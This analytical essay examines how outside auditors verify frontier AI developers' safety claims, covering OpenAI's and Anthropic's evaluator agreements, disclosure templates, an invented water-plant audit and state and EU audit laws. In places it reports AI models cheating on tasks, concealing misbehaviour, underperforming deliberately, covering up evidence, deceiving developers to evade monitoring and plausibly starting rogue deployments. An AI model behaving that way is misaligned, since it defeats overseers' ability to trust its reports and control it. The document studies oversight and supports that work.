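| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI supplied two versions, reasoning text and written answers | Anything beyond what it supplied | OpenAI had to approve the post | Answers that the model's behaviour contradicts |
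| Hugging Face investigation, August | Seven questions agreed in advance; six days on site | Queries to the main model; any non-public information in the report | Published, subject to OpenAI's redactions | An official account that the records contradict |
| METR and Redwood Research's monitoring review, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information, with no independent right to disclose the redactions | Full report for OpenAI, broad summary for the public | Claims about monitoring that the code contradicts |
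| METR at Anthropic, October | Employee-level access for six researchers | Information covered by narrow grounds for redaction | No company veto | Many omissions, and forgeries that ordinary staff would recognise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo Research may suggest names | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property; confidential evidence in reports | Apollo Research's own conclusions, with a special rule for facts learned from staff | False claims about the agreed models; some omissions, through refusals it can report |
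| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI selects the tests and models, approves the team and decides on further requests | Non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Transluce has editorial control and takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing | Test results that the transcripts contradict; some omissions, through refused requests |

Auditors in all six engagements depend heavily on records that the company controls. Without hardware attestation or an outside witness, they would most likely discover a lie through conflicting records or an employee who spoke up.

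### What employees may tell an auditor

Apollo Research has accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose the water-plant developer had the same rule, and an engineer told the auditor about the version with fewer filters. The auditor could use the tip to decide where to look, because the rule restricts only publication. To publish it, the auditor would ask the company to formally attest that the version exists. If the company refused, the auditor would need other proof, such as an entry in the code, and might not find any because the agreed access covered only the public model. Without proof, the auditor could report that the company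 had declined to attest, but not that the version existed.

The rule would do little harm to an audit of a cooperative developer. Employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a formal check would catch some of their mistakes. A selective developer could use the rule to keep a true and important fact out of the report, but it would have to issue a public refusal. That refusal might do the developer little harm, because a company protecting a trade secret would issue exactly the same one. A dishonest developer could attest to something false, but it would then be on record as telling a specific lie that at least one employee could recognise.

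The terms also affect whether an employee would speak up. NPR reports that Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. Such an employee therefore cannot talk to them in confidence. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that they have a way to obtain statements from the company about what they learn informally. This helps assessors who already know whom to ask, but not much when they have no reason to suspect that an employee exists or knows something relevant.

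OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether OpenAI was justified, but thinks the dismissals could discourage other employees from sharing information with outsiders.

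The three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access to safety-relevant information. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

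The researchers know first-hand how OpenAI treats its auditors, but they also have an obvious grievance against it, and OpenAI may have had a legitimate confidentiality rule to enforce. An outsider can't tell from these accounts which side is right about the dismissals. Even if every dismissal was fair, employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be careful about what they say to auditors. Companies could reduce this problem by specifying in advance what staff may tell auditors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

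### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are important because employees know what an outsider has overlooked. She also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Old messages would be especially useful for auditing a developer that is dishonest or selective about what it discloses, because staff wrote them for one another, often before anyone had planned an audit.

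Mother Jones argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. This objection combines control over conclusions with control over evidence. Apollo Research and Transluce can reach their own conclusions, and nothing in their announced terms lets OpenAI rewrite those conclusions, but they lack independent control over the evidence.

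Mowshowitz's objection bears most directly on deception by companies. He writes that none of the four assignments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will mainly look for misbehaviour by models, or for weaknesses in the tests meant to detect it. They might come across a broken promise, but no one is assigned to compare OpenAI's public statements with its managers' actions.

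Some critics still see value in the programme. Mowshowitz calls the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, and welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreement to them. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, finds the scope of METR's work extremely narrow but considers the agreements a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the assessors will have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI's plans with Transluce support the claim that access will grow. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results influence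 release decisions, but they have not finalised the details.

The critics are right on the main factual dispute, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's strongest defence is that these are pilots, and the 2027 assessment will be an early test of that defence. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments begin with at least three areas: monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. The November assignments are mostly about alignment, but the summer review by METR and Redwood Research found serious weaknesses in monitoring and permissions, which is a good reason to extend the programme to both.

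### Minimum conditions for independence

Two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, published an open letter that now serves as a useful measure of them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Brundage, Casper and several leaders of Transluce, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

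- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and to speak freely to the company's board. Companies may redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
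- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive a harsh report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Customers' data and other third parties' data can be exceptions.

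OpenAI's agreements meet the condition about variety fairly well, since four organisations with different methods will look at related problems. They fall short on access, and Apollo Research's staff rules are far from allowing candid one-on-one conversation. The agreement with Transluce allows redaction of "other non-public information", a much broader category than the letter's list, and bars publication of any results about internal-only models. It comes closer to the letter on contact with the board, because Transluce can go directly to the Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI does not resolve its complaints. The letter's conditions would be stricter for Accenture than AAL-2's are. If Accenture's other business with Anthropic is significant, it would not qualify as an embedded evaluator under the letter.

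Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. This removes a direct financial reason to please OpenAI, but Transluce would still have to work on machines that belong to the company it is assessing. An adversarial developer could observe what the assessors searched for and prepare for their next question. A cooperative developer would have no reason to do this, but the assessors might not be able to tell which kind of developer they were dealing with.

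An evaluator that takes no money from a company can also depend on it for access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 and wants to place evaluators inside other developers too. Apollo Research calls its own pilot a first step towards broader rights. Both have something to lose if OpenAI decides that a report was unfair and invites someone else next time. The letter's protections against lawsuits and loss of funding would not stop a company from declining to renew an invitation. Several of Transluce's leaders signed the letter in September, and in November the organisation accepted weaker terms. Without a right to enter, an evaluator that finds a company's terms too restrictive can either accept and disclose them, as Transluce did, or stay outside and see less.

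## How audit reports should say what was taken on trust

Suppose the water-plant auditor reports, "We found no evidence that the model can help with an attack." The auditor might have tested this many times, or might only have read a company memo about somebody else's tests. The sentence would be true either way, so a reader could not tell whether the auditor had checked the claim or relied on the company's account.

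Suppose an audit finding rests on 300 failed attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success and all *n* attempts fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that this chance is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 300 failures, the limit is about 1%. But if the auditor made only 50 of the attempts and took the other 250 from the developer's log, the auditor's own evidence supports a limit of about 6%. If the auditor reports the two sets of attempts separately, readers can choose between the two figures according to how far they trust the log. Neither figure applies to the model on sale if the developer secretly sent the queries to a weaker model.

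### What auditors should disclose

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, made an early case for spelling out what a safety test takes for granted. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and outside experts to review the justifications. For an existing model, they list three main assumptions:

- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
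- The test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test would also fail the real task.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

Seven more assumptions concern predictions about future models. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests and that high-risk development should stop.

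Any of these assumptions could fail even at an honest company. Barnett and Thiergart mention honesty only in passing, when they remark that testers could better track what goes into future models if developers had to report it honestly. They also leave the developer to write the list of assumptions. A developer hiding a version would be unlikely to declare that its list of versions might be incomplete, so the auditor has to write that assumption.

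Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew on 25 earlier works to design a template for reporting evaluations. Authors would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations throughout, and would give six kinds of context:

- the auditors' expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings obsolete
- how they evaluated it
- their access to the system, and their time, computing power and funding
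- how they got the job and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

They then scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, many of them by the developers themselves. A score of 0 meant a report contained nothing on a topic, and 2 meant comprehensive coverage. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Of the 25 earlier works, 23 made stating assumptions a central recommendation, yet only 12 of the 20 reports stated any, and none did so comprehensively. The reports were therefore weakest on the context readers need to judge how far the evidence depended on the company. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining that nobody had reviewed the work.

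OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to report the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the methods they used to draw out its abilities, and their checks for distortions such as cheating. The budget matters because a model that shows no evidence of an ability at one budget may show it at a larger one. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for one set of cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The playbook also asks evaluators to check whether the model underperformed deliberately, but it doesn't ask them to list the facts they took from the company. A report could therefore cover every item and still not show readers which facts came from a developer that shared information selectively.

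In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and the evaluation's purpose, method, model settings and limitations. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The interval accounts for how the score might have differed with other questions of the same kind, but not for the chance that the company supplied the wrong model, so an auditor has to disclose that risk in words.

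Brundage and colleagues make the most far-reaching recommendations about what the company controls. They want auditors to report what the audit excluded and why, including any denial of access, along with the level of assurance and any reservations about the conclusion. Auditors should explain their reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and the final record should include its objections where appropriate. The public might get only a summary written by the company, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. A sceptical reader would find such a summary useful only if the auditor also linked each conclusion to the company representations that support it.

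### METR's reports on GPT-5, internal agents and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. METR used an AI system to help review the model's reasoning text, found many cases of cheating, and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. METR's findings therefore depended partly on what OpenAI told it.

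Lucas Sato of METR later listed omissions from the public report, including details of the checklist and its specific language, some longer extracts of reasoning text, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. But exact wording matters when a developer may be selective. To take an invented example, "we did not train the model on its reasoning text" rules out more than "we did not train the final model on its reasoning text". Sato also confirmed that METR had tested the version called gpt-5-thinking and agreed that it would be good to specify this.

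METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and received non-public information, such as how the companies used them. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report March*, 2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a copy of METR's summary on the aggregator Backlist.

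METR stated near the top of the public version that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it had noted. A statement like this is useful in any audit report because it shows readers whether the missing passages matter, but it can only cover material the auditor has seen. A selective developer does most of its selecting before the auditor sees anything, so readers also need a list of what the auditor requested and did not receive.

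Companies have little reason to invent evidence that their own agents could go rogue, so the information they provide is fairly credible when it supports an unfavourable conclusion and deserves more caution when it supports a reassuring one.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains both kinds of conclusion. METR tried to measure how long a software task, in human working time, the model could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

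| How METR scored cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR said that it considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR plainly disclosed that its own measurement could not settle the question and that its conclusion relied partly on information from the company. A reader who suspected OpenAI of sharing scores selectively would still want to know which other benchmarks it had run.

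Independent checks on such scores are rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. Differences in set-up could explain many of these gaps, but a company's score is not a safe substitute for an independent one.

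METR also drew some reassurance from incidents OpenAI had shared in which the model had cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report these, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies. Because the incidents are unflattering to OpenAI, they are strong evidence that the model misbehaved, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened. A selective developer could share the milder incidents and withhold the rest. METR's inference is reasonable under the cooperative assumption, and a report could note that it depends on that assumption.

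| | GPT-5 | Frontier Risk Report | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR examined itself | Test performance, cheating, and signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning text | The abilities and behaviour of internal models | Performance and cheating on software tasks, and the model's awareness of its surroundings |
| What METR took from the companies | Checklist answers and the reasoning text itself | Information about internal use | Other benchmark scores, incident reports and answers about OpenAI's main safety claims |
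| Limits METR admitted | Redactions, including the checklist's wording; the method needs considerable work as models improve | A one-month assessment window; redactions noted in the report | No robust measurement; no way to check from outside whether models had learned to evade monitoring; OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions |

METR has used other helpful forms of disclosure in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. METR (2025) listed the public evidence for one such report by type. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disclosed that its copy contained five passages missing from the public version. In a later review, METR (2026) tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its own conclusions. It named three non-public sources behind Anthropic's report: internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a staff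 survey on the use of AI. It also said that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so readers know that they are taking that decision on trust.

Sometimes a short label is enough to show what was taken on trust. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels each model evaluation "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR also discloses in the same document that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models.

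### A model statement

An auditor could combine these practices in a statement of seven parts. The entries below continue the invented water-plant audit.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| The claim | The public version failed all 50 of our attempts to make it complete a simulated attack on a water plant's control system. |
| Exact model and date | Version 3.1 with its standard filters and no tools, through the company's API, 4–22 May. |
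| Evidence the auditor gathered | We wrote the tasks, ran the 50 attempts and read every transcript. |
| Company representations relied on | "The API served version 3.1 without modification." "Our staff made 250 earlier attempts, and all failed." |
| What the company refused or redacted | We asked for a list of all versions. The company refused, citing customer confidentiality. It removed nothing from this report. |
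| Who could have falsified the evidence unnoticed | The company could have sent our queries to another model or edited its log of the 250 attempts. It could not have edited our transcripts after we saved them. |
| What would end the conclusion's validity | Any change to the weights, filters or tools; a new public method of getting round the filters; in any case, 22 August. |

The auditor should quote the company's statements word for word and give the name or position of the person who made them. A paraphrase can hide a careful qualification, and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible if the statement turns out to be false.

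For the entry on falsification, the auditor can use Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades, which rank records by who could have altered them. AI agents could alter records, as well as people. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and urged companies to treat the tools that record it as critical to security. If an agent at the water-plant developer ran the 250 attempts and also had permission to edit the log, the auditor should name the agent in this entry, even if every employee is honest.

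The last part follows Brundage and colleagues, who want each certificate to specify the model version, safety settings and release route it depends on. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The invented auditor avoids the problem by treating any change as large enough, a rule that is easy to apply but could make the conclusion invalid within days.

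### One conclusion for three kinds of developer

The same evidence supports different conclusions depending on what the reader believes about the developer. If the developer is cooperative, the auditor could write:

"Version 3.1 failed in all 50 of our attempts and all 250 of the company's. Assuming the company's records are accurate and its attempts were comparable with ours, we estimate with 95% confidence that it would succeed in no more than about 1% of such attempts."

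A selective developer would not lie about the 250 failures, but it might have made other attempts and not mentioned them. The auditor should then leave the company's attempts out of the estimate:

"Version 3.1 failed all 50 of our attempts, which suggests a success rate of at most about 6%. The company did not confirm that its 250 reported failures were its only attempts, and it refused to list its other versions. We give no opinion on those versions."

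The auditor could improve this second conclusion by asking a more precise question: "Has any version of any of your models ever completed this task or a similar one, in any test?" A selective developer, which will mislead but not lie, would have to answer truthfully or refuse, and the auditor could report either response. Detailed written representations are therefore quite effective against this kind of developer.

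They are much less effective against an adversarial developer, which could simply answer "no". For a reader who fears this, the auditor could write:

"The answers we received through the company's API did not complete the task. We could not establish that they came from version 3.1, so we cannot say whether that version can complete it."

This conclusion is almost useless to a customer, but it accurately reflects what the evidence can support. The customer can also see from it what further work to ask for, such as repeating the tests through an ordinary account that the company cannot link to the auditor.

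An auditor could include all three of these in the report, each beginning with the assumption it requires, instead of choosing one and implying an opinion of the company's character. An insurer with a small exposure might accept the first, while a government buying the model for critical infrastructure might consider only the third safe to rely on.

### When a refusal should count against the company

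If the company refuses to list its versions, the auditor cannot reach a conclusion about the missing ones, whatever the company's motives. An adverse inference goes further by treating the refusal as evidence that something is wrong. Whether this is fair depends on how often a company with nothing to hide would also refuse.

Suppose that 10% of companies in this position have a dangerous version to hide, and that 90% of those would refuse to provide the list. If 60% of the innocent companies would also refuse, to protect their customers' privacy, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden dangerous version only from 10% to about 14%. Now suppose the auditor offers to read the list at the company's offices, without copying it and with customers' names removed. If only 5% of the innocent companies would refuse this offer, and 90% of those with a dangerous version still would, a refusal raises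 the chance from 10% to about 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should first offer an arrangement that addresses the company's stated reason for refusing.

An auditor should treat a refusal as unjustified only after asking for something relevant to the claim being audited, allowing reasonable time, and offering a safer way to provide it. Brundage and colleagues suggest supervised work on company premises, for example. They also want independent arbitrators to settle disputes over access, which would help when the auditor cannot judge a claim of trade secrecy.

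Auditors should also limit what they infer from missing material to what that material could have shown. If a company refuses to list its model versions, the auditor has reason to suspect an undisclosed version, but the refusal is weak evidence about whether the public version passed its tests honestly. If the company refuses many unrelated requests, the auditor may reasonably trust its other statements less.

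A company can avoid an official refusal by excluding a subject before the audit begins. If the contract covers only the public version of a model, the auditor has no right to ask about other versions, and could truthfully report that the company granted every request. The auditor should therefore also disclose what they asked to include during negotiations and what the company would not accept. Apollo Research's right to report that OpenAI declined to attest to a fact is also useful only if readers know how much weight to give that refusal.

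### Objections to longer disclosures

Busy readers may skip a long list of caveats, and could easily miss an important one even when the auditor is candid. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the notice about OpenAI's approval at the top of the post, but put the more important warning in a footnote, where it said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR also said there that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", that it understood OpenAI's review to be about confidentiality, and that it had not changed its conclusions because of the review.

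The best answer to this objection is to put the most important assumption in the same sentence as the conclusion. "If the company supplied the model it sells, that model failed our tests" is only slightly longer than "the model failed our tests", and a journalist who quotes it will probably quote the condition too. The seven-part statement can follow on one page, with the full evidence after it. Reuel and colleagues similarly favour giving researchers and policy readers separate views of the same record. They warn that requiring evaluators to fill in new forms duplicates work, and that such forms are not widely used. Their system collects much of the information automatically from existing sources, but an auditor would still have to write down what the company had said in private.

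Another objection is that disclosures protect auditors from blame. An auditor could do very little work, list everything else as an assumption, and point to the list when something went wrong. This is a serious problem because a complete list of assumptions can make a poor audit look careful. The auditor should therefore explain why each representation went unchecked and what checking it would have required. A minimum standard would also help. For example, AAL-2 includes confirming that the audited model is the deployed one, so an auditor who took this on trust could not claim that level. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

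Publishing a list of the gaps could also help someone cheat. The audited company usually learns little from the list, since it already knows which records it withheld, but the list could help the next company that the same auditor examines, criminals, and perhaps future models that encounter the report in training. ISED recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. Barnett and Thiergart likewise make an exception to publication when disclosing an assumption would alert malicious people to a new threat.

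Auditors can follow this advice and still inform the public. The water-plant auditor could publish that nobody had checked the company's internal logs, but tell only the board and a regulator which servers lacked reliable records. The auditor should also keep future sampling plans secret from the company and choose some of the next checks at random. Then, even if the company has read about this year's gaps, it won't know which ones the auditor will examine next year.

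## Which assumption audit laws and accords make

The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic worked by invitation, but a legislature can act without one. It can punish a developer for lying, though this has an effect only if somebody discovers the lie. It can also make discovery more likely by giving outsiders powers of inspection or access to records that the developer does not control. AI laws only partly assume that developers are honest. Lawmakers in three American states and the European Union foresaw false statements and set penalties for them, but the states did much less to help anyone discover them.

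### Bans on false statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibit, in nearly the same terms, companies that train frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

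On a plain reading, the three bans also cover what a company tells its auditor, because none is limited to public statements. All three exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest developer with sensible grounds for its mistake is therefore exempt, but a careless one may not be. The word "misleading" also covers some of what a selective developer does, because a true statement can mislead by omission.

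The water-plant developer might escape the ban anyway. In all three acts, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
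- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that coaches an untrained person through an attack on a water plant does none of these as long as the person stays in charge. If the developer is large and its framework covers such attacks, lying about following the framework would still be illegal. Otherwise, the auditor may be relying on a claim that the company would not be punished under these laws for falsifying.

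According to National Law Review, New York's original RAISE Act prohibited knowingly false statements and omissions in documents produced under the act and protected employees from retaliation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The final act covers statements outside the required documents and no longer requires the state to prove that the company knew a statement was false. But it does not mention omissions and has no section on whistleblowers.

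The maximum penalties also fell. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its limits by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (previously $30 million). In California, amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the final maximum as $1 million per violation. Illinois has the same limits as New York. In both states, the penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to mislead people about catastrophic risk.

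### The annual audit in Illinois

Only Illinois requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. It also bans false statements, so the auditor apparently has to judge whether the developer has misled people about its risks.

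The auditor has few explicit powers for that task. The company must provide "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. An auditor could argue that this covers raw logs, internal messages and perhaps the model itself, but the act does not mention interviews, unannounced visits or tests of a model. It also does not require records that the company could not have altered. To protect secrets or security, the company may insist that the auditor read everything on company premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking.

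The company also chooses the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of bribery, but they don't prevent a company from picking a lenient auditor or replacing a strict one the next year. The act does not require companies to rotate auditors, and it has no cooling-off periods like those in AAL-2.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. This could help against a company that withholds material, since financial auditing standards already allow an adverse inference. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, but the act does not specifically require a list of what the company refused to provide. The audit is broader than AAL-1 because it covers the company's internal controls. However, an auditor could apparently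 finish it without confirming which model is on sale, a check that AAL-2 requires.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company chooses what to redact and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it. The act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some. At AAL-3, by contrast, an oversight body always sees the full text.

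This audit is useful for an honest company with weak procedures. It could also catch a company whose own documents contradict its public claims, but it would be much less likely to catch one willing to falsify those documents.

### Employees and the public as sources of evidence

Whistleblower protection punishes retaliation, but it may do more to help people outside the company detect problems, because it gives them a source that the company's managers do not control. California and Illinois both forbid developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's act. Illinois defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only built the water-plant model's special version for one customer might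 not qualify.

Large developers in both states must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Illinois, the company must give the reporting employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the employee has accused. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. In California, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

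The Illinois list of recipients for protected disclosures includes the state agency, the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not the outside auditor, who might make the best use of a tip. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. That amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may cover a conversation with the auditor, but a cautious employee might not want to be the first to rely on it.

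All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Most such incidents involve death or injury, so the reports would usually come after the harm. One kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawmakers thus planned for models that deceive companies, but outsiders would rarely witness such an incident, so the state would normally have to rely on the company to report it.

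### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two further laws in September 2026, and both mainly regulate auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with a state agency from 2029. Auditors may not examine their own work or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months may not take part.

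AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to disclose any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". A reader could learn from this that the water-plant developer had refused to list its versions. But the auditor delivers the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The law also gives auditors no right to demand access and sets no penalty for a company that lies to them, though an auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration.

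The other law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 2028 the state must have criteria for choosing them and procedures for removing them, for example if they misrepresent something in their audit reports. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary.

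Earlier drafts of SB 813 offered developers a large reward for taking part. Under the first, a developer that was sued over harm could defend itself by showing that an approved body had certified the model. A later draft replaced this defense with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This weakens the incentive to seek an audit, but it also gives developers less to gain from deceiving the auditor. That is probably a reasonable tradeoff while audits still depend so heavily on the company's records.

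MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, calls the two laws a first step towards future audit requirements. If California later requires audits, it will already have rules about who may conduct them but will still have to decide what auditors may inspect.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) goes further, because it lets a public authority gather evidence itself. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission, rather than the company, chooses any independent experts who carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access through an API or other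 technical means, including access to source code.

Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to refusing access to the model. Because the article covers incomplete information, the Commission would not have to show that a selective developer's omission had made some other statement misleading. Article 87 extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

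These powers are strong against a company that refuses or answers carelessly, but weaker against one willing to substitute a different model. The Commission must state in its request what it wants, why, and by when, which gives the provider time to prepare. The AI Office may also begin with a "structured dialogue", which suits a cooperative provider better than an adversarial one. Neither article provides for a surprise visit or requires proof that the API serves the model on sale.

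Article 75 of the act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to an adversarial design. When a company builds a product on its own model, the article gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. Under a separate 2019 regulation, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. Such an inspection could secure records before staff had time to edit them, though it would not reveal edits they had already made.

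The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is less strict. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. They choose the evaluators themselves. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access to these models after release, and not to retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules. This gives the public a source of evidence besides the evaluators the company picked.

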